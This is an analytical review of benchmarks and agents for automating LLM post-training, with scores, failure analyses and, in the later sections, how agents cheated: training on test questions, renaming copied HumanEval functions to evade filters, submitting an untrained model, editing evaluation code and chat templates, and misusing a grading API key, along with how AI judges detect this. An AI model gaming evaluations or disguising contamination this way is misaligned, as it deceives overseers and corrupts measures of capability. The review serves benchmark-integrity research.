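It is also unclear whether M3's 37.1 is on the usual scale. The site's description names five target benchmarks and omits HealthBench-Easy and ArenaHard-Writing, perhaps only for brevity. A plain average over those five would give Opus 4.6 a score of 34.4 instead of 23.2, so if MiniMax calculated M3's score that way, it is not comparable with the usual scores. Until someone else repeats the test, M3's score is weak evidence that any agent has passed Opus 4.8.

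Small open models still do badly without special training. Qwen3.5-9B scored 7.7 in the RSI-Dojo runs, almost exactly what an agent would get by returning every model unchanged. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 13.1.

### PostTrainBench-Lite

OpenAI used the shorter PostTrainBench-Lite to test GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra did better than GPT-5.5 at preparing training data and at completing experiments within the five-hour limit. But they often settled on a narrow set of strategies and could not reliably carry out a full post-training recipe across different base models and goals.

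OpenAI also found that current and earlier models sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation at higher reasoning effort, which lowered their scores. In the original PostTrainBench tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max likewise scored lower at high effort (17.2) than at medium (19.7), although GPT-5.3 Codex gained four points from the higher setting.

A company's assessment of its own model deserves some caution, but this one is fairly critical, and OpenAI had little to gain from understating GPT-5.6's ability to do research. However, a developer may prefer to report that its model can't yet automate AI research, because a model that could would face stricter safety requirements.

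The RSI-Dojo team ran other agents on Lite, again with the weaker GPU and extra help. A score of 100 would mean the agent matched or beat the official instruct model in all 12 projects.

| Agent | Lite average | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 44.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 42.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62.9 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 63.2 |

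The score for each base model is based on only four projects, so one complete failure can lower it by up to 25 points. This may be why GLM-5.2 scores so much lower with Qwen3-4B than with SmolLM3-3B. The averages are steadier, but a Lite score still can't replace a full one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are nine points apart on Lite but less than two apart on the full benchmark, where they had twice as much time and more kinds of task.

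### Which targets are easy and which are hard

Agents can improve some of the full benchmark's seven targets much more than others. For each target, the table gives the best average that any agent reached on the original tests.

| Target benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Best agent, March 2026 | Official instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 85.0 |
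| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 55.9 (GPT-5.2) | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 42.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 71.5 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 28.0 (GPT-5.4) | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 10.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 29.2 |

Function calling improves most because the model has little to learn. The request already contains the values, and the model has to put them into a call of the right form. Agents can find public collections of such calls, including glaive-function-calling, and ordinary SFT on them is enough. Worked examples in the prompt hardly help on BFCL, so the agents' training achieved a gain there that prompting could not.

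On GSM8K and HumanEval, the best agents scored about 11 points above the base models given examples and about 30 points below the official models. Some of the agents' training evidently taught more than the answer format, but most of the gap between the base and official models remained.

On AIME and HealthBench-Easy, no agent's fine-tuning beat putting a few examples in the prompt. AIME needs long chains of correct reasoning, and a model that solves one competition problem in twenty won't learn to solve the rest by imitating solutions for a few hours. Later work has not obviously solved this. In RSI-Dojo, frontier agents practised on 281 fine-tuning tasks, many of them in difficult mathematics, and their attempts at the mathematics tasks rarely produced a measurable gain.

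Creative writing is a demanding target because each text is compared with one from the official Qwen3-1.7B. If the score is a win rate, even the best agent's models lost about nine in ten comparisons. According to the RSI-Dojo team, large gains on this target often come from distilling a bigger model that runs on the same machine. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used this method in 10 of its 28 projects, while Claude Fable 5 used it in its official runs only for writing and health. The rules allow distillation, but a high score achieved this way is weaker evidence of the agent's skill, because training a model to copy a better writer is a simple method.

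Opus 4.8's total of 33.8 doesn't establish that agents have since improved on the hard targets too. An agent would score 33.9 if it matched the official models on BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval and only repeated the best March results on the other four. Opus 4.8 has certainly improved outside function calling, because function calling can contribute at most 7.5 points, but that improvement could be entirely in school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short Python functions (HumanEval).

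### When agents beat the official models

Rank and colleagues highlight three wins over official models, but the one on GPQA is too close to count. The other two are in function calling: GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89% with Gemma-3-4B, compared with 67% for the official model, and an agent scored 91% with SmolLM3-3B, compared with 84%.

These wins were easier because the agent could tune for the test and ignore everything else. It could train Gemma to produce exactly one function call whatever the user wrote. This behaviour would be a serious fault in an assistant, which must also recognise when no function fits or when the user has left out a necessary value.

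The SmolLM3 result is the more impressive of the two, although the margin is smaller. Hugging Face had trained the official SmolLM3 model specifically for tool use, so the company was at least partly pursuing the same goal.

The Gemma result also calls for caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, which are in a public file labelled as training data. It did so with three of the four base models. The 89% must come from a run that PostTrainBench's AI judge passed, but the judge can miss violations.

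Rank and colleagues conclude that agents can beat human engineering on narrow targets. The function-calling results support this if "narrow" means a single test. PostTrainBench's overall score has the same limit, because an agent's score comes from 28 separate models, each trained for one test, while the official score comes from four models that each take all seven tests. Even an agent that reached the official score of 51.1 would not have shown that it could make a single model as broadly capable as the official Qwen or Gemma.

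### What TREX and FT-Agent achieved

On FT-Bench, TREX improved its small model on all ten tasks. The average gain was 193% of the gap between the small model and the much larger Qwen3-235B, where 100% would mean matching the larger model. TREX's model beat Qwen3-235B on at least four tasks. Three were scoring examples above, namely clinical notes, cancer abstracts and film reviews. The average gain on the five tasks not used as examples was about 132%, so it must have beaten Qwen3-235B on at least one of those too.

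The clinical notes, cancer abstracts and film reviews all came with labelled examples, which fits the finding that TREX made progress more easily when it had a training set. With such examples, beating a large general-purpose model is much like beating Google's Gemma on BFCL, because the small model only has to do one task.

FT-Agent had the best result on 10 of the 13 FT-Dojo tasks. The most meaningful comparison is with OpenHands, because the other two were with the model before fine-tuning and with researchers working under tight limits. If FT-Agent and OpenHands were equally good, FT-Agent would still win 10 or more of the 13 tasks about one time in 20. FT-Agent is therefore probably better, but several of its wins depend on a few test questions.

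Ma and colleagues made both TREX and FT-Bench, and Li and colleagues made both FT-Agent and FT-Dojo, so each group could develop its agent with the benchmark's tasks in view. This could have raised the agents' scores without any impropriety, because any design choice that happened to suit the tasks would have looked like a good one. The results show that a purpose-built agent can fine-tune small models usefully, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do on tasks its makers had never seen. PostTrainBench has less of this problem because it tests other companies' agents.

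### Are the agents as good as human experts?

Ma and colleagues also compare TREX with human experts, but the experts had fine-tuned different base models, which is a large flaw. For example, an expert might raise Gemma-3-4B from almost 0% to 50% on HumanEval, while an agent raises Qwen3-4B to 70%. The agent would have the better model, but the expert would have improved their model far more, because Qwen3-4B could already solve 67.7% of the problems with a few examples in the prompt.

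Comparing improvements instead of final scores doesn't fix this, because it favours whoever started with the weaker model. In the PostTrainBench results above, with all four agents, Gemma gained more over prompting than Qwen3-4B did. The comparison with the experts can show whether TREX's final model is as useful as theirs for a given task, but not whether TREX is as good at fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues avoided this flaw, since their researchers and FT-Agent trained the same model. But the researchers were limited to two training runs per task, which few engineers would accept in practice, so they are a weak standard. PostTrainBench has no results from engineers working under the agents' limits, so it can't show whether a person would score above 33.8 in the same ten hours per project.

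## What do agents do during a run, and what holds them back?

Most agents don't use all ten hours that PostTrainBench gives them. In the March 2026 tests, GPT-5.3 Codex at its default setting averaged 53 minutes per project. Logs from these and later runs show how agents spend their time, which methods they choose and which mistakes they repeat. Several groups have tried to prevent these mistakes by improving the software around the agent, and one has trained the agent's underlying model.

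### One method, and hours to spare

Rank and colleagues examined the training scripts from all the runs and found that every agent relied mainly on SFT. Only Claude models tried GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its projects, all on tasks with answers that a program can check, and Claude Opus 4.6 used it in 3%. Both always began with SFT. Sonnet 4.6 made the only attempt at preference training, using DPO for creative writing.

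The scores don't show whether GRPO helped. Sonnet 4.6 used it on both HumanEval and GSM8K. It had the best HumanEval result of any agent, but its GSM8K models averaged 25.7%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved without reinforcement learning.

When using SFT, GPT-5.3 Codex chose LoRA in nearly every project, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two-thirds of its projects. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script, compared with one or two for GPT-5.3 Codex. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents treat the choice of method as settled and put their effort into data and settings.

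With a one-hour limit, agents scored about 10 to 12, compared with 7.5 for the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at a limit of about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Although it used only about four of those ten hours on average, the longer limit may still help because a few projects need the time. Rank and colleagues found that, within each scaffold, agents with longer runs scored higher, and they suggest that making agents use the full time could raise scores. The correlation only weakly supports this, since a better agent may work longer because it still has ideas worth trying.

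The scaffold can also end a run too soon. Claude Code can run commands in the background, and the agent may finish its last message believing that training will continue. In these tests, training stopped when the session ended, so Rank and colleagues added a warning to Claude Code's instructions.

More reasoning before each action lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score but raised GPT-5.3 Codex's. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 1.89 million tokens per run instead of 0.96 million. Its context window holds 400,000 tokens, so the scaffold had to condense earlier work more often, and Rank and colleagues think this caused the drop. But GPT-5.3 Codex's score improved even though its token use rose from 10.6 million to 29.1 million, so condensing more often can't always be harmful.

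### How many experiments help?

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes later runs, in which agents differed greatly in how they experimented. The table covers all 28 PostTrainBench projects. An iteration counts as helpful if it improved the score locally.

| Agent | Iterations | Helpful | Share | Iterations per project | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
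| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 112 | 19% | 20.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 108 | 21% | 18.6 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 57 | 41% | 5.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 98 | 49% | 7.2 | 36.4 |

GPT-5.4 tended to run small experiments, such as LoRA on a few hundred examples or merging two models. DeepSeek ran about a third as many iterations as GPT-5.4, and nearly half of its own helped.

The shares of helpful iterations exaggerate the difference in skill, because an agent that keeps going has to beat a better model in its later attempts. Suppose that helpful means a new best score, and that an agent's attempts are equally good, with scores that differ only by luck. Counting the first attempt, the agent would set a new best 2.6 times on average in seven attempts, a share of 37%, and 3.6 times in 21 attempts, a share of only 17%. DeepSeek averaged 3.5 helpful iterations per project, well above the 2.6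 expected from luck, while GPT-5.4 averaged 4.0, only slightly above the expected 3.6.

GPT-5.4 had a larger total number of helpful iterations than DeepSeek but finished ten points lower, so its improvements must have been smaller. Part of DeepSeek's lead comes from distillation, which neither GPT model used in any project.

### Models that don't stop

GPT-5.4 often left the end-of-text setting unchanged, and its trained models gave overly long answers. Under the base model's settings, the software stops generating text only at the end-of-sequence token, but the agent trains the model on conversations in which each answer ends with an end-of-turn token. Unless the agent adds this token to the settings, the model may continue past a finished answer until it reaches the length limit. A grading program that looks for the answer at the end of the text may then miss it.

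LoRA can lead to the same symptom, probably because it usually leaves the layers that read and output tokens unchanged, which makes it hard for the model to learn to produce a special token that was rare in pretraining. RSI-Dojo found that training all the weights and setting the end token correctly prevented many of these failures.

In a random sample of 100 practice runs by frontier agents, 23 had an end-token failure. The team then gave the agents written guidance on this and other common errors, and 14 of another 100 runs had the failure, a drop that could partly be chance. The guidance worked much better against training on too little data, which fell from 22 runs to 3. An agent can follow that advice by choosing a bigger dataset. Fixing an end-token failure may take one line in a settings file, but the agent first has to find out which end token its particular model and template use.

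### Molecules and patent paragraphs

Rambling is easy to see in a model's output and has a known remedy, but other failures require the agent to work out why training went wrong. Li and colleagues traced two projects in which FT-Agent, their agent for FT-Dojo, tried to do this, and it was much more successful in one than in the other.

In one run, FT-Agent trained a model to edit molecules. The first attempt scored 2% because the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, was corrupted. In later rounds, the agent corrected the data format, used the chemistry program RDKit to remove strings that don't describe a possible molecule, and trained for more steps. It also matched the mix of editing operations to the benchmark. Accuracy rose to 56%.

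The untouched model scored 34% on the validation questions. If the 56% comes from the same questions, more than half of the rise was only recovery from the damage done by the first attempt. The remaining 22 points are still a large gain, which the agent achieved by removing specific faults.

In the second project, the model had to pick the paragraph of an earlier patent that justifies rejecting a claim. Before fine-tuning, it scored 29% on the validation questions.

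| Round | FT-Agent's plan | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | LoRA on examples with a written reason for the correct paragraph | 34% |
| 1 | Add longer reasons and NEFTune, which adds random noise during training to reduce overfitting | 23% |
| 2 | Drop NEFTune, keep reasons that contrast the paragraphs | 15% |
| 3 | Keep only examples whose quotations match the source strictly | 8% |
| 4 | Choose harder examples, judged by word overlap | 30% |
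| 5 | Set quotas for each level of difficulty | 32% |
| 6 | Judge checkpoints by how well they pick paragraphs | 16% |
| 7 | Return to the first configuration | 34% |

After seven more rounds, the agent was back where it had started. Li and colleagues call this "shotgun debugging", meaning that it tried one general-purpose remedy after another without finding the cause. They conclude that the agent matches patterns instead of reasoning about causes, citing words such as "likely" and "appears" in its notes. But a careful researcher would also hedge after a single experiment.

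The notes suggest that the agent had trouble carrying out its experiments as well as interpreting them. After round 2, it recognised that the model was learning to write plausible reasons without getting better at choosing paragraphs. It tried to fix this in round 6, but the code still evaluated checkpoints by their loss. In round 5, the group of hardest examples was empty, and in round 7 the agent left out the main change it had planned. Three of the seven later rounds therefore didn't test the intended idea, and the agent learned this only after training.

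FT-Agent raised accuracy on the test questions from 34% to 44% in the run that Li and colleagues use for their main results.

A project on drawing charts failed in a similar way. In round 8, FT-Agent applied successive filters to check that the example code compiled, drew something and was short enough. Each filter was reasonable, but together they cut the training data from about 1,800 examples to 27. The share of validation questions with a working chart fell from 20% to 4%, or from five charts to one.

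### Checking before training

Counting the examples before training would have exposed the faulty filter. FT-Agent makes such checks, but it stops only if the dataset is empty or has a similarly serious fault. If a filter removes an unusually large share of the data, FT-Agent records a warning and continues.

The agent's other checks save a good deal of time. A program first looks for errors in the code, file paths and settings. The agent then processes a small sample and trains on it briefly to catch wrong formats or an exploding loss. Full training starts only if these checks pass. OpenHands, the comparison agent, used the same language model and training tools, but some of its runs crashed after hours of work, for example because the GPU ran out of memory.

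FT-Agent averaged 8.77 rounds per task, and OpenHands averaged 3.69. FT-Agent also improved its model in a larger share of rounds (24% versus 17%), which gave it 2.1 improvements per task, compared with 0.6 for OpenHands. The extra rounds raised the average cost of model calls from $3.92 to $5.73.

The checks may not fully explain FT-Agent's results. FT-Agent also keeps short summaries of earlier rounds, starts from the best configuration so far and studies the model's wrong answers. Li and colleagues didn't test it with only the checks removed.

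They did replace GPT-5.2, the model that plans the experiments, with the older GPT-4o. On the test questions, accuracy fell from 44% to 29% for patent paragraphs and from 36% to 20% for charts, and they conclude that a strong planner is necessary. The validation questions give weaker support for this conclusion, since accuracy fell only from 40% to 38% for patent paragraphs and rose from 20% to 24% for charts.

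### TREX's tree of experiments

Once an agent can run its experiments reliably, it has to decide which one to build on. If it always refines the best model so far, it may miss a better approach whose first version did poorly. TREX, the agent that Ma and colleagues built for FT-Bench, arranges its experiments in a tree and uses a standard search rule to choose the next one to develop. The first round sets a baseline, and each later round grows from an earlier one. TREX picks the experiment $v$ with the highest value of

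$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{P(v)}}{N_v}}$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of visits to $v$, $Q_v$ the total reward from those visits and $N_{P(v)}$ the number of visits to the experiment that $v$ grew from. The reward is the normalised score on the task. The first term favours experiments that have gone well, and the second favours those that TREX has rarely tried to develop. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

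Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the parent has six visits. An experiment with four visits and an average reward of 0.50 scores $0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83$. Another with one visit and a reward of 0.45 scores $0.45 + 0.67 = 1.12$. TREX therefore develops the second experiment next, despite its lower reward.

TREX plans the new experiment using a condensed history of the experiments on the path from the baseline, other attempts with the same parent, and notable successes and failures elsewhere in the tree.

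With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, TREX made 200 attempts beyond the baselines on FT-Bench. Of these, 173 ran successfully and 38 improved the score. With the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, 147 ran successfully and 17 improved the score. Gemini's changes to the training settings helped in 22% of attempts and its changes to the data in 18%, a difference too small to show that one kind of change works better.

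Ma and colleagues tested parts of TREX on two tasks, tool use and organic reactions. The tree search gave steadier progress than always developing the best experiment or always continuing from the latest one. TREX also has a library of ready-made functions for loading, scoring, generating and filtering data. Without the library, the gains were much smaller, and data-processing errors interrupted more experiments. The tree search, the library and the examination of failed answers each seemed to help, but Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

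### Procedures for the agent to follow

TREX's library makes data processing more reliable. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole project by giving the agent written procedures and scripts for data, training, evaluation, and planning and record-keeping. Before training, the agent has to compare its examples with the format of the test. After each evaluation, it has to look at 15 random answers and decide whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the template. The printed trace of the Gemma project showed no such study of failures.

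The procedures raised GPT-5.4's PostTrainBench score from 23.2 to 26.9 in the Codex scaffold and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6 in OpenCode. The weaker agent gained about twice as much, perhaps because it made more of the errors that the procedures prevent.

Yu and colleagues also removed one part at a time, using GPT-5.4 on only the Qwen3-4B projects. Removing the evaluation procedure raised the share of evaluation commands that failed from 7.6% to 22.8%. Removing planning and record-keeping raised it to 19.6%, as the agent lost track of which model to evaluate and which fixes had already worked.

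The effects on the score are harder to interpret. The agent scored 32.6 with all the procedures and 26.7 with none, but only 20.2 when only the training procedure was missing. Perhaps the other procedures depend on files that the missing one would have created. Chance may also have contributed, since GPT-5.5's two results for Qwen3-4B differed by five points.

*DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on data and keeps the training program fixed. It separates searching for new datasets from cleaning and combining them. Agents on Curation-Bench mostly tried small variations of one idea, but DataMaster can go back to searching when one line of work stops producing gains. All lines of work share the datasets found so far and a record of what worked.

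On GPQA, Du and colleagues report 31.02% for DataMaster's model and 30.35% for the official instruct model. If they used all 448 questions and a single model, the lead is three answers, which is effectively a tie. That is still a good result for changing only the data, though GPQA was already one of the targets on which agents came closest to the official models.

### Training the agent itself

AutoTrainess and DataMaster leave the agent's language model unchanged, while RSI-Dojo trains it on records of successful fine-tuning projects. The practice tasks come from tests that an automatic pipeline found in recent conference papers and on the evaluation platform InspectAI. The pipeline found 547 candidates, got 315 running, and kept 281 after dropping those that gave unstable results or failed to distinguish a small model from a stronger one.

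Frontier agents spent up to five hours on each of these tasks. The team discarded sessions that showed known bad habits, such as end-token errors or repeatedly changing the recipe without examining the failures, and sessions in which the final model had not measurably improved. The remaining 324 sessions were turned into 1,240 training examples for ordinary SFT.

This raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 7.7 to 16.5. Much of the improvement was in basic reliability. Before its own training, the 35B model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 projects, and afterwards it did so in all of them. The number of projects in which it beat the base model rose from 11 to 26. Its total gain over the base models roughly quadrupled, so its average gain per successful project must also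 have risen.

Both filters seem to have helped. On PostTrainBench-Lite, the 35B model scored 30.7 with only the behaviour filter, 26.1 with only the outcome filter and 53.3 with both. More than half of the gain over the behaviour filter alone comes from function calling, where projects tend to succeed or fail outright, so another round of training might give a smaller difference.

### General skill or practice?

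The trained agent learned to set the end token, choose suitable public data, study failures and continue training at a lower learning rate once a first run has worked. These habits should be useful in almost any SFT project. Its results also improved with all four of PostTrainBench's base models, so it hadn't just memorised a recipe for one of them.

However, the practice tasks closely resemble the test. In both, the agent gets a small model, a named benchmark and a few hours. During the test it had instructions from AutoTrainess, and during practice it had an extended version of them. The team had also downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published PostTrainBench runs, which made finding data easier. Some practice tasks came from InspectAI, which PostTrainBench uses for part of its testing. The paper doesn't describe removing PostTrainBench's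 seven targets from the practice tasks, so some overlap is possible.

The agent also did better on the kinds of task it had practised. Many of its practice tasks covered general questions, mathematics and medicine, and among the five agents the team compared, it ranked first on GPQA and second on GSM8K and HealthBench. It did worse on creative writing, where distillation would have helped, because none of its training records contained distillation and it didn't learn to use the method.

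The results are good evidence that a fairly small open model can learn to run SFT projects of this kind about as well as GLM-5.2. They are weak evidence that it can train models in general, because the team didn't test the agent on a different kind of project, such as reinforcement learning in an interactive environment. The team acknowledges that its tasks mostly follow PostTrainBench's format, and it plans to add longer projects like those in RSIBench-Data. It also hasn't yet had the agent train a better version of itself.

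## How do agents cheat, and how do the benchmarks detect it?

RSI-Dojo also discarded practice sessions with detected cheating before training its own agent. On a fine-tuning benchmark, the simplest way to cheat is to train the model on the test questions. An agent on PostTrainBench can do this because the questions are public and it knows the target benchmark, chooses its own training data and has unrestricted internet access. PostTrainBench also gives the agent a script that runs the real test, whereas MLE-bench can withhold its test answers.

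Public benchmark questions also get into training data without an agent putting them there. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) identified leaked questions in four recent base models and rescored the models with no credit for those questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 100% to 3.7% on HumanEval and from 91.2% to 17.2% on GSM8K. By this count, about 96% of HumanEval had leaked. The new scores don't measure the model's real skill, because it might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points on average over 20 benchmarks, so leakage on this scale is avoidable.

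### What the agents did

For their March 2026 paper, Rank and colleagues had an AI judge audit the runs of the agents they had most recently added. The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents.

Some agents copied the test outright. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Others wrote test questions into their scripts and presented the questions as new examples. Claude Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval functions and added "_custom" to their names, but left the logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. In the Gemma project, Opus 4.5 had filtered out contaminated examples by looking for function names, and renamed copies like these could have passed that filter.

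In other cases, the agent derived its training data from the test. Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data for those questions. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's evaluation files and matched its training examples to the benchmark's themes and grading criteria.

Kimi K2.5 also handed in a model it hadn't trained. After several failed attempts to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, it submitted the official instruct version and disclosed this in a note in its script. A Claude model noticed that the same instruct version was good at function calling, but then reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

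A few agents interfered with the evaluation. In early trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent changed the evaluation code to inflate its scores. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and introduced the judge, but agents still found ways around the fixed chat templates. Gemini 3 Pro had trained SmolLM3 with the wrong template, so it changed the model's configuration to make the script treat SmolLM3 as a Qwen model and apply a different template. It told the user this in its final message. According to the changelog on the PostTrainBench website, the team reran affected projects for five agents in March because agents had edited the template.

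The last kind of violation was misusing the OpenAI API key that agents receive for grading. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B for creative writing, and after two and a half hours it noted that it was not allowed to use the key to make training data. It then spent hours on training runs that produced garbled text. At about the seventh hour, it used the key to generate training examples with GPT-4o mini. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

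### Deliberate or mistaken?

GPT-5.1 Codex Max's use of BFCL test questions is the clearest candidate for an honest mistake. The questions were in a public file labelled as training data, and Rank and colleagues say the agent often failed to recognise what the file contained. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake, although comparing the file with the questions in the evaluation script would have revealed the mistake.

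Indirect contamination can also be accidental. Opus 4.6 used a public collection of coding exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval. Professional developers also have to search for such overlaps. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, describes a comparison of the models' post-training data with 30 benchmarks. The developers removed 20,671 examples, only about 0.09% of the data, which matched questions from 22 of the benchmarks.

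MiniMax's comment about overfitting and Kimi's note about the instruct model show that the agents knew what they were doing, but both left a plain record of it. The renamed HumanEval functions are more worrying, because the new names served no purpose in training and made the copies harder to find.

If a model was trained on the test, its score isn't evidence of the agent's skill, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Intent does matter for conclusions about the agent's honesty, but the 23 flags don't separate deliberate cases from accidental ones.

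### An AI judge reads the code

In the original version, the judge was an agent, GPT-5.1 Codex running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It examined the code from a run and gave separate verdicts on whether the tested agent had used test data for training and whether it had used a forbidden model. It gave no verdict on misuse of the API key.

The judge's instructions on data are slightly inconsistent. They forbid using data when it is unclear whether it overlaps with the test, but they also say to report contamination only if the arguments for it are at least as strong as those against. A strict judge and a lenient one could therefore decide the same unclear case differently, and both could claim to be following the instructions.

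They also permit agents to look at the test questions, as long as the questions don't enter the training data. This makes the data that Opus 4.6 wrote for its BFCL failures hard to classify. An agent that sees its model confuse dates and then writes new examples with dates is studying failures as any good engineer would, but an agent that writes a near copy of each failed question is training on the test. There is no sharp line between the two, though Rank and colleagues count the Opus case as contamination.

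*PostTrainBench* acknowledges that its judge may miss violations or raise false alarms. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) provides an outside check on missed violations. It applied its own AI judge to records of 90 PostTrainBench runs, including 11 that PostTrainBench's auditors had found to involve cheating. The second judge flagged ten of the 11. The record of the run it missed did not include the script for preparing the training data, so a judge that relies on reading code could not be expected to catch the cheating. The agreement is encouraging, but two judges can overlook the same trick.

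Another possible problem is that an OpenAI model judged other OpenAI models and may have favoured them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested a Claude judge and a GPT judge for this kind of favouritism and found no significant sign of it in either. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of verdicts. They agreed least on a task where the data contained no pattern to learn, with one judge finding cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

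BAITBENCH also shows the advantage of a hidden test. In one of its tasks, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table, and rows from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test. The agent can get a very low error by looking up the source's other values. In half the runs, the instructions expressly warn against this. The hidden test has only new sources, so the lookup fails there. In the two tasks of this type, every run that the judges labelled as cheating did worse on the hidden test, usually by a wide margin. PostTrainBench has no hidden questions, so it depends on the judge to notice copying.

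### What the penalty does to the scores

A run that fails the judge's check gets the base model's score. This rule has a large effect on Opus 4.6, which attempted every project three times and so made 12 HumanEval runs, three with each of four base models. Eight of its 12 flags concerned HumanEval, and none concerned SmolLM3. If each flag belongs to a different run, Opus 4.6 broke the rules in eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other three base models.

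The judge flagged eight of the twelve runs behind Opus 4.6's published HumanEval average of 24.7%, so most of the scores in that average are penalties. If the flagged runs received about 12.8%, the average for the base models, the other four must have averaged about 48%, which is higher than any agent's published average. Leaving out the flagged runs would raise Opus 4.6's total score from 23.2 to about 25.7. If the judge had missed all eight and the models from those runs had scored 100%, the total would have been about 29.4.

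The penalty may also have decided the order of the leading agents. GPT-5.1 Codex Max came fifth with a score of 19.7. Its BFCL average was only 30.8%, probably because of the mislabelled file. If it had used legitimate data and matched Opus 4.6's BFCL average, it would have scored 23.1, almost level with first place.

A penalty of this size does little to discourage an agent whose honest attempts have produced nothing better than the base model. Getting caught would not lower its score, while cheating that the judge misses would raise it. Kimi K2.5 was in this position when it submitted the official Qwen model.

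### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Rank and colleagues point out that Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. They see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, and argue that better agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But their counts don't support the correlation once we adjust for the number of runs. The last column of the table gives the overall BAITBENCH cheating rate for each agent that took both tests.

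| Agent | PostTrainBench score | Runs | Contamination flags | Flags per 100 runs | Cheating on BAITBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 84 | 12 | 14 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.8 to 17.8 | at least 84 | 1 substantive | about 1 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3 | 28 | at least 4 | at least 14 | 21% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5 | 28 | at least 2 | at least 7 | – |

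The figures for Kimi and MiniMax are minimums, because Rank and colleagues give only the number of benchmarks on which each agent cheated. Even so, Kimi K2.5 broke the rules at least as often per run as Opus 4.6 and scored less than half as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-best agent, had as many runs as Opus 4.6 and was never flagged. With only five agents, a weak correlation between score and cheating could go unnoticed, but the two best agents are at opposite ends of the range of cheating rates.

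The argument that stronger agents cheat in more sophisticated ways has somewhat more support. Opus 4.6 disguised its copies, while MiniMax simply loaded the test. But Kimi K2.5, a much weaker agent, used the most varied methods.

An agent's behaviour on one benchmark also poorly predicts its behaviour on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the planted shortcut in 62% of its BAITBENCH runs. Kimi's low rate on BAITBENCH is misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. It cheated in 47% of the rest. The benchmarks also count different things. PostTrainBench explicitly forbids training on the test, while half the BAITBENCH runs had no warning about the shortcuts.

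### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

Stating a rule is not enough to prevent cheating. All the agents on PostTrainBench showed that they knew the contamination rules. On BAITBENCH, an explicit warning against shortcuts lowered the average rate of cheating only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the warning. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

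The PostTrainBench team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to harden the benchmark against reward hacking. This version puts a floor on scores, so an agent that accidentally damages a model gets the same base score as one the judge catches cheating. Readers need the judge's verdicts to tell the two apart.

Version 1.2, from September, includes written rules for a judge that checks API use. These rules cover the kind of violation that GPT-5.1 Codex Max committed, which fell outside the original judge's two verdicts.

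Other researchers have tried to make cheating harder. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a system that can train only from the assigned base model, so the agent cannot substitute another model. The system also records a digital fingerprint of every data source so that an auditor can reconstruct exactly what went into training. The RSI-Dojo team downloaded suitable datasets in advance, partly to make cheating harder. Such measures leave the agent less to decide, and a benchmark that supplies all the data does not test whether the agent can find any.

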